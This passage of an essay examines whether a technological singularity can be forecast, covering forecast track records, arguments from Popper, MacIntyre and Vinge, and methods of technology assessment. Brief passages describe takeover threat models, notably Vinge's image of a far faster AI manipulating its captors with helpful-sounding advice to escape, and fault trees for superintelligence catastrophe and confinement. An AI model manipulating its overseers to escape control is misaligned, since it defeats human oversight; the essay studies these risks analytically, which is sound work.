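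The main omission, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is technologies that nobody predicted. A forecaster whose ten safe predictions all came true would score 100 per cent, even after missing the one invention that changed warfare.

Their clearest finding is that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about physical technology. The 38 statements on sensing, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Part of this gap comes from forecasters who contradicted each other. For example, one source said aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns and another said they would not, and such a pair can average only about 0.5 whichever is right. But Albright found a similar gap and suggested that computers were easier to forecast because their capability and cost had followed steady trends. If so, forecasts about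 information technology will be more accurate only while those trends continue.

Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods, such as extrapolating trends, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Predicted dates were about as likely to be too late as too early.

Forecasters can grade their own predictions far more generously than others do. In 2010 Kurzweil judged 86 per cent of his 147 predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade predictions from one of the books those predictions came from, they judged fewer than half true.

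### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, has also looked for sudden jumps in past technology. It counted a jump as large when a single event advanced a measure by more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had found ten such jumps across 38 trends. One was the atomic bomb, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives.

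About a third of the trends contained a large jump, but the group had looked for trends likely to contain one, so this share overstates how common such jumps are. They are therefore uncommon, but not so rare that an assessor can rule them out.

The definition also makes jumps easier to find in slow trends. Explosives had improved little for centuries, so one invention could easily bring more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. METR's time horizon for AI systems has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019. A hundred years at that rate is about 186 doublings, or a factor of 10⁵⁶, so even an extremely capable new system would not count as a large discontinuity. A singularity could therefore occur without any jump of the kind AI Impacts looked for.

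### Forecasts about AI

Early forecasts of human-level AI were poor. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2012 the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found little difference between the dates given by experts and non-experts, or between predictions that had already failed and those still open. These findings are a good reason to distrust such dates, but they are weak evidence about forecasts based on measurements of modern systems.

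More recently, experts have tended to underestimate AI's progress on specific tests. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their AI models had achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts in FRI's 2022 tournament had expected this to happen about five years later, and superforecasters about ten years later. FRI later scored four of the tournament's questions about AI tests. On average, experts had given the actual results a probability of about 25 per cent, and superforecasters about 10 per cent.

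Experts also forecast that in 2026 AI would solve 14 per cent of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The best result so far is 33 per cent. The organisers keep updating the problems, so the two figures may not refer to the same set, but the gap is large.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. According to a self-assessment of its predictions for 2025, measured progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, or roughly eight months' progress in a year. A forecast between the scenario's pace and the experts' would have been more accurate than either, but most of these questions concern test scores, which improve faster than firms and laws adapt. Modis forecast adoption, and he underestimated the growth in internet use.

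### From these cases to a singularity

Rutherford's mistake is a reason to ask sceptics which mechanism they have ruled out. Even if better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, faster chip production or a new research method might. Fusion is a reason to ask advocates which steps remain after the mechanism works. Neither case gives a probability for a singularity, nor does a 76 per cent score for forecasts about tanks and drones.

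The nearest precedents are the two changes Hanson identifies in the growth of the world economy, the arrival of farming and of industry. Two such changes in about 10,000 years suggest a 2 per cent chance of another in the next century. But an assessor could measure time in doublings of the economy instead of years. Hanson estimates that the economy doubled every 900 years between the two changes, or about 11 times in all. It now doubles about every 15 years, or nearly seven times a century. If such a change happens once every 11 doublings on average, the chance of one in the next century is about 45 per cent. Both estimates use the same two events, and an assessor cannot tell from those events whether to count in years or doublings.

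## Can a radical invention be predicted in principle?

Better data might narrow the gap between estimates of 2 per cent and 45 per cent for the chance of a singularity in the next century. Some writers think no data could, because radical inventions are unpredictable by nature. Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argue that such inventions depend on knowledge nobody has yet, and Vinge argues that a singularity would involve minds greater than ours. David Collingridge makes a more practical argument about when the effects of a technology become visible. All four arguments allow more forecasting than people who cite them usually admit.

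### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that we can't predict the course of history, in a preface that *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. His argument runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
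3. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history.

According to *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper concluded from this that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns looks like such a theory.

Popper argued that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable because if we could say today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already know it. He applied this argument to calculating machines too, since no machine can predict its own future results before working them out. The argument is convincing about what will be discovered, but not about how much. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year and hire enough examiners without knowing what any application will contain.

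The conclusion also applies only to the parts of the future that depend on new knowledge, and Popper accepted this limit on his argument. Everyone who will be 30 in 2050 is already alive, so demographers can estimate their number fairly well whatever scientists discover.

A singularity would depend heavily on new knowledge, so Popper's argument applies to it. But the argument applies equally to the forecast that there will be no singularity, because someone who says that machines will never design better machines is also predicting what people will discover. Boden, who thinks nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead, could use Popper's argument to reject Kurzweil's dates, but not to show that a singularity is unlikely.

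### MacIntyre and the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who had lectured on *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs* in 1972, made a similar point in his book *After Virtue* (MacIntyre, 1981), using an example suggested by Popper. Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. As an argument:

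1. To predict an invention, you must be able to say what it is.
2. If the invention depends on a radically new concept, you can say what it is only if you already have the concept.
3. Forming the concept is the essential part of inventing the thing.
4. So anyone who can predict such an invention has already made it.

The claim that forming the concept is the essential part of inventing something is true of the wheel, but not of machines that are easier to imagine than to build. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. Good defined the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, and engineers are still trying to build one.

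You can also describe an invention by what it does, without knowing how it works. The Stone Age forecaster could have said that within a thousand years two people would be able to move a load that then took twenty. That forecast has a date and a level of performance, and from it he could have expected more trade and larger buildings. It could have come true through the wheel, a better sledge or a canal boat. Most forecasts of a singularity are of this kind. Vinge (2005) told a conference that the exact form of the change was unclear, but that its essential feature was creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

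A forecast that specifies only what an invention will do misses any effect that depends on how it works. Someone in 1880 might have predicted a private vehicle that could travel at 60 miles an hour, and even the growth of suburbs. But they could not have predicted that its exhaust would poison children with lead, because that depended on the engine and the fuel. An assessor who knows only that a future machine will do research better than people is in the same position.

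Whether an invention is predictable also depends on what the forecaster knows. An engineer who has seen a secret prototype can forecast an invention that would surprise everyone else. Nobody can tell an assessor what AI companies will discover in 2030, but the companies could disclose their unpublished discoveries.

### Vinge and minds greater than ours

Vinge's argument depends on who will be making the inventions:

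1. If technical progress continues, it will produce minds greater than human ones.
2. Those minds will then drive further progress.
3. We cannot foresee what minds much greater than ours will do, just as a goldfish cannot foresee what we will do.
4. Therefore we cannot foresee the course of progress once they exist.

Vinge reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology might do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set unknowable civilisations millions of years ahead, but their extrapolations now put such civilisations in the near future.

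Chess shows that the claim about greater minds is right about a player's moves but wrong about the result of the game. If you could predict every move of a much stronger player, you could play those moves yourself, and the player wouldn't be stronger than you. But you can still predict who will win, because a lead of 400 rating points means odds of ten to one, and doubling the lead raises them to a hundred to one. The result therefore gets easier to predict as the gap widens, even though the moves get harder to predict. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were far weaker players than either Deep Blue or Kasparov.

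We can predict the winner because we know that both players want to win and that neither can change the rules. We may know neither of these things about a superhuman machine, and predicting that it will get what it wants is useful only if we know what that is. Dan Clemmensen (1998) made a similar objection when Hanson offered a mathematical model of behaviour after a singularity, calling the model's assumptions about a superintelligence's structure and motives reasonable but unsupported.

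### The 1998 dispute

In 1998 Hanson organised a debate on these questions. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that discussions of the idea tended to wander, so he asked 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did. Vinge replied to them, and anyone could then join a two-week email discussion. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later reprinted many of the comments.

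Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, objected to the word "unknowable". He argued that an event is predictable if we have grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others, even if we can't be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, anyone who had followed the race could give Bill Clinton a very high chance of winning. Nielsen thought we could at least rule out some futures, because a superhuman machine would have to obey physical laws. It could not send signals faster than light, for instance. He added that we can find new limits without new physics. In 1982, physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

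Vinge had once suggested that after a singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure, but he later conceded that some such goals were impossible.

An older case shows how well a physical limit can work. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the efficiency of an engine driven by heat has a maximum that depends only on its highest and lowest temperatures. In modern terms,

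$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with temperatures in kelvin. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work. The limit holds for jet engines and nuclear power stations, neither of which Carnot could have described. It doesn't hold for fuel cells, which make electricity from fuel without turning it into heat first, so an assessor has to check that a law really covers the invention in question. Physical limits can also be too loose to help. The speed of light would allow a passenger to cross the Atlantic in about a fiftieth of a second, which tells an airline nothing about its next aircraft.

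Bostrom warned that if we could know nothing about life after a singularity, we would have no reason to try to bring about a good one, since we couldn't tell what our actions would lead to. He proposed forecasting from values. The people who created the first superintelligence would give it goals, and it would have the power to reshape the world to meet them. We could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time and ask what world each would produce. Bostrom saw two difficulties. Even if we knew that a machine's goal was to create as much pleasure as possible, we might be unable to work out what it would build. Its makers might also give it the wrong goals by mistake. He treated such mistakes as an exception, but they are now one of the main worries of alignment researchers, and the risk of them makes a list of human values a much less reliable guide.

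Hanson disputed the goldfish analogy, arguing that goldfish don't understand us because they can't understand anything abstract. Since humans can think abstractly and already have sciences of mind, he saw no reason someone couldn't explain a greater mind to us, at least in general terms. A group can also understand things that none of its members could understand alone. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities", as it always has, rather than end abruptly.

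Hal Finney, a programmer, argued that a creature can predict a greater mind without understanding it. In a post preserved in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he pointed out that butterflies fly away from people, some of whom do try to catch them, and that lice and cockroaches live very successfully among us. Insects know almost nothing about people, but their instincts capture the few things that matter to them. Finney concluded that we might predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour in the same way. The obvious weakness in his examples is that nothing in a cockroach's instincts prepared it for insecticide. It could cope with people's regular habits but not with their inventions, which are what an assessor most needs to know about.

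By the end, Vinge had weakened his claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, though his intuition still favoured the stronger version. Hanson (1998) found little to object to in this and turned to how fast change would come. Nine days later he gave up on a focused debate, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

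The debate settled one disagreement, leaving hardly anyone to argue that the future is literally unknowable. Even Vinge (1998) ranked possible futures. He thought the most likely was a very sudden singularity that grew out of networks of many small computing devices. The second most likely, in his view, was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software.

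### Collingridge's dilemma

Popper, MacIntyre and Vinge are concerned with whether anyone can predict an invention. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, asked what happens once the invention exists. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described a dilemma that people who practise technology assessment still discuss:

1. To prevent a technology's harmful effects, society must know about them while it can still change the technology.
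2. The effects are hard to predict until many people use the technology.
3. By then, firms and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.
4. So society usually learns of the harm too late to prevent it cheaply.

"When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote. He was generalising from experience and did not prove this, and there are exceptions. In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding lead to petrol stopped engines knocking. By 1925, before most of the world's cars existed, doctors and physiologists were publicly warning about lead in exhaust fumes. Governments failed to act on this early warning, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. By contrast, refrigerators and spray cans had used the gases known as CFCs for decades when chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer,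 yet a 1987 treaty led rich countries to stop making most of them by 1996. Substitutes were available, so even a well-established technology could be replaced.

The time a government has to act depends on how fast the technology spreads. If harm becomes visible at 10 million users, and the technology stays easy to change until it has 100 million, the government has to act within about 3.3 doublings. That gives it six and a half years if the number of users doubles every two years, but only ten months if it doubles every three months. If the harm becomes visible only at 200 million users, the technology is already hard to change.

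An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case, because much of it could happen inside one company before public use had revealed the machines' effects. Vinge also thought that control might become impossible as well as expensive. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each week outside would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to devise helpful-sounding advice that would lead to escape. A machine that fast is hypothetical, but even a much smaller speed advantage would leave its overseers less time to learn from their mistakes.

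### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

People who call a singularity "unpredictable" may mean several different things. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, separates them with two questions, most accessibly in a 2010 article in *Nature*. The first is whether we have a sound basis for assigning probabilities. The second is whether we know the possible outcomes and agree on how to describe and value them. The answers form a grid with four cells, and each cell fits some question about a singularity.

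| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound basis for probabilities | Risk: how often will faulty chips interrupt a training run? | Ambiguity: if people merged with machines, would humanity have survived? |
| No sound basis for probabilities | Uncertainty: once AI does all AI research, will progress keep accelerating? | Ignorance: what will minds far beyond ours invent? |

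Data centre operators have records of chip failures, so they can calculate the risk of another failure much as an insurer would. No such records exist for fully automated AI research, so although we can describe what acceleration would look like, estimates of r for that stage are extrapolations. Ambiguity would remain even if humans were certain to merge with machines, because some people would call the result a triumph and others extinction. We also can't list what a superhuman mind would invent, let alone say how likely each invention is.

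Anyone willing to bet can put a probability on anything, including "something not on the list", but the number may be of little use. If the outcomes on your list would cost 5 on average, and you give a 10 per cent chance to something unlisted that might cost anything from nothing to 1,000, the expected cost could be anywhere from 4.5 to 104.5. The range is this wide because you can't describe the unlisted outcome well enough to narrow down its cost.

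Questions can move from one cell to another. For most physicists, the discovery of fission moved the atomic bomb from ignorance to uncertainty within weeks. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research could do something similar for part of the singularity question, though it would not settle whether the result was desirable.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also go wrong because people believe it. Belief in an intelligence explosion could bring one closer by encouraging companies to race, but a warning can delay one. MacIntyre noted that rivals try to predict one another while hiding their own plans. A company or government that reads a forecast about itself can also change its plans.

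Imagine an agency that estimates a 60 per cent chance that some company will lose control of a self-improving system, if nobody reacts to the estimate. Each ten points in the published figure lead companies to add safeguards that lower the true chance by five points. If the agency publishes f per cent, the true chance is

$$p = 60 - \frac{f}{2}$$

Suppose publishing a forecast of 60 per cent cuts the true chance to 30, while publishing 40 per cent leaves it at 40, so that only the second forecast is right. In 1954 Herbert Simon, who later made the failed prediction about machines doing all human work, showed that an accurate public forecast exists as long as people's reactions change with the forecast without sudden jumps. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached a similar result the same year.

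Governments often react in jumps. If the true chance of the invention is 60 per cent without a ban on the research and 5 per cent with one, and a government would impose the ban only at a published figure of 50 per cent or more, no published figure can be right. Any figure below 50 leaves the true chance at 60, and any figure of 50 or more cuts it to 5.

The agency could say instead that the chance is 60 per cent *if nobody acts*. Publishing that forecast doesn't make it false, but if people do act, nobody can check whether it was true. Something like this happened with the "millennium bug", when programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, few serious failures followed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated.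 Anyone who scored the warning only by what happened would have counted it as a false alarm.

### What remains predictable

An assessor can still forecast:

- what no machine will do, where a well-tested physical law covers it;
- how well a technology will perform over the next few years, described by what it does, for as long as a measured trend continues;
- who will win when one side is far more capable, if the goals and the rules are known;
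- effects that follow from what an invention does, however it works, such as a fall in the price of anything machines make more cheaply;
- what would follow if stated conditions were met.

An assessor cannot reliably forecast:

- the design of an invention that depends on a concept nobody has yet, or the side effects of that design;
- the date of a breakthrough that no measured trend leads up to;
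- what minds far beyond ours will want, if their makers can't control it, or what they will invent;
- the chance of an event that people will suddenly act to prevent once they read the forecast.

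## Which assessment methods fail, and how they can be adjusted

Assessors can still forecast performance, physical limits and the consequences of stated conditions, but the usual methods of technology assessment require more than that. These methods were designed mainly for technologies such as dams, drugs and power stations, which change little while an assessment is under way. A technology that speeds up its own development violates a different assumption in each method, so each needs a different adjustment.

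### Prediction, scenarios and interpretation

Armin Grunwald, who proposed vision assessment, distinguishes three ways studies of the future can help people decide. Which of these is available depends on how much the studies disagree.

*Prediction* works when they converge. Astronomers agree about the next eclipse, so a tour operator can simply plan around it.

*Scenarios* are suitable when forecasts differ moderately. Grunwald's example is energy, where estimates of world demand in 2050 differed by factors of two to four, but experts had reasons to rule out anything more extreme. Planners can look for decisions that work across this "corridor" of plausible futures.

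When nobody can agree on the limits of plausible futures, assessors are left with *interpretation*, which means asking what people's images of the future reveal about their present hopes, fears and assumptions. *Hermeneutic technology assessment* (Mehnert and Grunwald, 2024) treats this as a correction and extension of the older methods.

Grunwald compares prediction to weather forecasting, which is most reliable when the weather is settled and nobody needs a forecast. In the interview *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), he says that assessors have no data from the future and should act as mapmakers, showing decision-makers several routes and the likely drawbacks of each. He is especially wary of claims that there is no alternative. Vinge made such a claim when he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will.

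Only some of the questions about a singularity belong under interpretation. Both groups in FRI's study put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90 per cent, which is close to convergence, but they disagreed about explosive growth. It is therefore more useful for an assessor to classify each question separately than to assign the whole subject to one category.

### Expert panels

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the best-known form of expert panel, the Delphi method, at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. It has four steps:

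1. The organisers put the same questions to each expert separately.
2. They send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and ask those with unusual answers for their reasons.
3. The experts revise their answers.
4. The organisers repeat the process until the answers stop moving.

In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest answer was about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the true number lay between them.

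The Delphi method works best when experts make different mistakes that partly cancel out, and sharing information corrects the rest. Experts on a singularity can share all their information and still disagree because they have different background models. Suppose 11 members of a panel expect a singularity in 2035 and nine expect none. The median answer is 2035, but it becomes "never" if two of the 11 switch sides. Neither median shows how divided the panel is, and another round of questionnaires might only persuade the minority to stop objecting.

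In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method designed to draw out the best opposing arguments instead of a consensus. In a policy Delphi on a singularity, the organisers would publish each cluster of answers with the experts' reasons for it. They would also ask conditional questions, such as how long the next doubling of AI software would take if machines did all the research. Two experts who disagree about whether machines will ever do all the research might still give similar answers.

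### Scenarios

A typical scenario exercise starts with a list of the forces that could change a field. The team picks the two that are most uncertain and would matter most, combines their extremes into four stories, and tests its plans against each. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when its planners described a sharp rise in the oil price before it happened.

The choice of forces can exclude a singularity without anyone noticing. If a team chooses regulation (strict or loose) and public trust (high or low), it will write four stories about AI in 2050, and none of them has to mention machines that improve themselves. The timescale can also hide a singularity, because a story with one chapter per decade may leave out an intelligence explosion that takes three years.

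One adjustment is to write at least one scenario for each serious background model, even if the sponsor finds some of them absurd. Another is to start from the outcome and work backwards to what would have to happen first. A team that starts from an intelligence explosion, for example, would soon have to explain where the chips came from. A scenario should end when machines far more capable than humans start making the important decisions, because anything the team writes after that is guesswork.

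### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysts list a policy's consequences, put a price on each, multiply that by its probability, and discount later consequences. They recommend the policy if the benefits exceed the costs. They normally assume that the policy makes a small change to an economy that otherwise carries on much as before.

That assumption affects even the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce later benefits. Economists often calculate it as

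$$\text{discount rate} = \delta + \eta g$$

where δ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of income per person, and η measures how much less an extra pound is worth to people as they get richer. If δ is 1 per cent and η is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a discount rate of 3 per cent, and a benefit of £1 million in 20 years is worth about £554,000 today. With explosive growth of 30 per cent, the rate is 31 per cent and the same benefit is worth about £4,500. An analyst can't choose between these figures without first deciding whether there will be an explosion, and that was the question. The second figure also assumes that the people who receive the benefit share in the growth, which they might not.

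Assessors can fix this by calculating the probability at which a policy breaks even. Suppose outside inspection of AI companies would cost $20 billion over ten years, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would cause $1 trillion of damage, and inspection would halve the chance of one. Ignoring discounting, inspection is worth paying for if the chance of an explosion without it is above 4 per cent. Two people who put that chance at 10 and 40 per cent can agree on the policy. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent will still object, and someone who fears extinction will say that $1 trillion is far too low.

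### Constructive and real-time assessment

*Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) describes three parts of constructive technology assessment, which developed mainly in the Netherlands in the 1980s and 1990s. Assessors map a technology's stakeholders and recent technical development, run small, controlled trials to reveal unexpected effects, and arrange for designers to talk to the public. Designers can then treat social effects as design requirements alongside cost and speed.

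Using trials to guide a technology's design works if a trial of the current version shows how later versions will behave. A hospital that tries a new scanner on 50 patients learns something about the scanner it will later buy. But if each generation of AI systems designs the next, a trial of one generation may reveal little about its successor, and human designers may no longer be making the choices that the public wants to influence. The method could be adjusted to assess the process of improvement as well as the product. Developers and the public would agree which research decisions people must continue to make, and a company would have to repeat the trials before each new generation took over any research.

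Guston and Sarewitz proposed real-time assessment partly because social scientists usually arrive after the important technical choices. They would put them in the research programme from the start, with four jobs to do at the same time:

- *Analogical case studies* look at how people responded to earlier inventions. For artificial cells, one comparison would be with organ transplants and another with genetically modified crops.
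- *Research programme mapping* uses publications and interviews to find out which laboratories are doing what.
- *Communication and early warning* uses surveys and media analysis to track what people know, want and fear.
- *Technology assessment and choice* brings researchers and lay people together to discuss possible effects.

In the last of these, assessors write a scenario with the laboratory's researchers. Lay people and researchers then develop alternatives, and the researchers may change their plans in response. The assessors record which scenario comes closest to what happens. Guston and Sarewitz give the example of tiny crystals that could float in the air and absorb pollution. The public would probably ask what happens when people breathe them in, and it would be better for the researchers to hear that question before they finish the design.

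Real-time assessment suits an unpredictable technology better than the older methods because it relies on small decisions and frequent correction. Guston and Sarewitz point out that nobody can predict individual hurricanes far in advance, but building codes still reduce the damage. They add that this approach requires good monitoring of whatever is being managed.

This method also needs time, and a self-accelerating invention leaves less of it with each improvement. In the earlier model of AI software with r = 2, the first doubling takes 12 months and the series of doublings ends after 41. If a round of surveys, meetings and changes takes six months, the software improves by 37 per cent during the first round. Between months 30 and 36 it improves nearly fivefold, so the public would be discussing a version that the company had since replaced several times.

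Assessors would also have difficulty getting access to the research. Guston and Sarewitz thought that nanotechnology was already too widespread for a single assessment and suggested starting with pilot projects. Frontier AI research is easier to cover because it is concentrated in a few companies, but they publish less than universities do, so a map based on publications would miss much of their work. Assessors would need a right to see unpublished results, and companies would have to wait for each round of assessment to finish before taking the next large step. Guston and Sarewitz did not ask for either of these requirements, which would turn the assessment from a research programme into a form of regulation, so companies would resist them.

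### Has technology assessment ossified?

In *Technological Impact Assessment*, the Australian consultant Roger Clarke (2025) writes that technology assessment "has ossified" while the effects of technology have grown in scope and scale. He says official assessors now concentrate on economic benefits, pay less attention to harm, and hardly involve the public. He blames the approaches of the US Government Accountability Office and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which he says rely mainly on technical experts and treat the public as people to educate.

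Some evidence counts against the narrowing that Clarke describes. Van Zwanenberg, Ely and Stirling's *Emerging Technologies and Opportunities for International Science and Technology Foresight* found that many countries had moved away from narrow, expert-led exercises towards ones that consider a wider range of assumptions. The paper covers 1970 to 2010, so the narrowing could have come later. But in 2026 Grunwald and Frigo also described public participation as having spread to every branch of the field. Clarke's complaint may be fair to the American and international bodies he names but not to the German and Dutch ones.

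In *A Brief Overview of Technology/ical {Impact} Assessment*, a draft for a talk, Clarke (2025) notes that most research methods assume a stable subject that researchers can observe, and that an emerging technology is neither stable nor observable. He adds that forecasts based on past trends can't cope with discontinuities.

Clarke's remedy is a checklist for designing each assessment from scratch. The team considers the purpose, the technology and everyone with an interest in it, including "usees", his term for people affected by a system they never use. It revisits earlier decisions as it learns more. That would help with a singularity, since a team might well discover halfway through that it had defined "singularity" badly. But Clarke still limits an assessment to particular applications of a particular technology in particular contexts, as the American Act of 1972 did.

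### A list of breakthroughs for Finland's parliament

In 2012 the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future commissioned a method for anticipating radical inventions in every field at once. *Radical Technology Inquirer* (Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2018 version, which looks ahead to 2037.

One method starts from news of breakthroughs instead of experts' forecasts. Up to 2,600 people took part in a Finnish social media group where every discussion had to begin with a link to a report of a new advance. The organisers selected 1,600 of these links and sorted them into 100 "anticipated radical technologies". Each of these, such as driverless vehicles, is a problem that several competing approaches might solve, so nobody has to guess which approach will succeed.

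The team also listed 20 needs that any society has to meet, such as passenger transport, health care and safety. For each need, they described the dominant way of meeting it and a possible challenger. In passenger transport, the challenger to private cars is a driverless vehicle service.

They then scored the technologies:

1. For each pair of a technology and a need, they wrote a sentence about what the mature technology could do.
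2. They gave the pair 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 points. Three points means a likely effect of €2 to €20 per person a year in developed countries, or one to ten hours of each person's time. Ten means more than €200, or a weekly effect on at least one person in ten, from a technology that could make the challenger possible. Twenty means the same effect from a technology that the challenger can't do without.
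3. They added up each technology's points for all 20 needs.
4. They multiplied the sum by the technology's maturity, from 1 for a published theory to 7 for competing products with growing sales.

| Technology | Points for all needs | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | 191 | 5 | 955 |
| Autonomous cars and trucks | 134 | 5 | 670 |
| Environment scanning and positioning | 93 | 7 | 651 |
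| AI doing local work on a global basis | 159 | 4 | 636 |
| Reading and writing whole genomes | 90 | 7 | 630 |
| Cloud computing and storage | 57 | 7 | 399 |
| Curing and preventing dementia | 44 | 3 | 132 |

The first five rows show the five highest-ranked technologies. The last two show that the method favours technologies with many modest uses over those with one great use. The team designed it that way because of the internet, which in 1993 was not yet essential to anything but would have earned a few points almost everywhere. Deep learning's first place looks right in hindsight, although many people would also have ranked it first in 2018.

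Linturi and colleagues report one check of an earlier list, a follow-up of the 2013 edition that the Finnish parliament commissioned in 2016. The list had some clear misses, but the 25 highest-scoring technologies had matured fastest on average, followed by the next 25, and so on down the list. This is encouraging, and few foresight exercises get checked at all. But the method's own team did the checking, only three years into a 20-year forecast, and a technology can mature quickly without changing society. The team also suggests another possible explanation for this pattern, that technologies with uses in many industries attract steadier investment.

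In a second comparison, between the 2013 and 2018 editions, passenger transport made the most progress towards the challenger of the 20 needs, and help for disabled people made the least. This comparison is harder to interpret because the team completely redesigned its evaluation of technologies between the two editions. Part of the difference may come from the new scoring, although the team considers the results comparable enough.

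Two people made all 2,000 final judgements, after 88 experts had reviewed the work in 12 workshops. Linturi and colleagues defend having the same two people make every judgement because separate panels might mean different things by a score of five points. But the ranking then depends heavily on those two people's background models.

The method would probably miss a singularity because its scale has a ceiling. A technology can score at most 2,800 (20 points for each of 20 needs, multiplied by 7), so an invention that transformed every part of human life would score only about three times as much as deep learning did in 2018. The team also excluded a category for needs that might emerge later, such as digitising human consciousness, because it found no evidence that they were driving technology yet.

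The more serious gap is that the method doesn't follow how technologies affect each other year by year. Deep learning earns points for helping hospitals and hauliers, but none for shortening the time that the other 99 technologies take to mature. Suppose a technology at maturity level 4 needs five years for each further level, so that it reaches level 7 in 15 years. If better AI makes each level take half as long as the one before, it gets there in under nine. The team suggests filling this gap with a model by Osmo Kuusi, one of the method's designers, and Martin Meyer, which follows how discoveries in one technology lead to advances in others. If the method also scored every technology on how much it speeds up research, assessors could at least see where a feedback loop might start.

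### Pathway models

A long list helps an assessor notice possible breakthroughs, but breaking a breakthrough into steps is a better way to find out why two people disagree about it. A pathway model is a chain or tree of these steps, each with the probability that it happens if the earlier ones have.

In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. Engineers use these diagrams to trace how a reactor or an aircraft could fail. Some branches join at an "and", where every condition has to hold, and others at an "or", where any one is enough. Barrett and Baum's tree covers a machine that improves itself, the people who develop and manage it, and the points where someone could step in to reduce the risk. In a second paper, with Roman Yampolskiy, they applied the approach to a dispute between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.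 They traced the dispute to three questions, including whether people could judge a machine's values and whether they could give it good ones. Different answers greatly changed the estimated risk, and also changed how strictly it made sense to confine the machine.

The same can be done for a singularity. In an example with invented figures, assessors A and B agree that an intelligence explosion requires three things: someone builds AI systems that can do all AI research, feedback from those systems makes progress accelerate, and no bottleneck stops the acceleration early.

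| Step, given the ones before | A | B | A's figure divided by B's | B's total if B adopts A's figure for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The systems are built | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| Feedback accelerates progress | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5% |
| No bottleneck binds | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 3% |
| All three | 24% | 1% | 24 | |

A's total is 24 times B's, and that factor is the product of 1.6, 5 and 3. To divide the gap between the steps we can use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

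$$\ln 24 = \ln 1.6 + \ln 5 + \ln 3 \qquad 3.18 \approx 0.47 + 1.61 + 1.10$$

The second step accounts for about half of the gap, the third step for about one third, and the first step, which people argue about most in public, for only about one seventh. A and B should therefore fund measurements of the feedback, such as the experiments on research budgets that Cunningham and colleagues proposed, before they commission another survey about when AI will match human researchers.

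How much closer this would bring them depends on who turns out to be right. If the evidence leads both to adopt A's figure for the second step, B's estimate rises to 5 per cent while A's stays at 24. If it leads both to adopt B's figure, A's estimate falls to 4.8 per cent, less than four points from B's.

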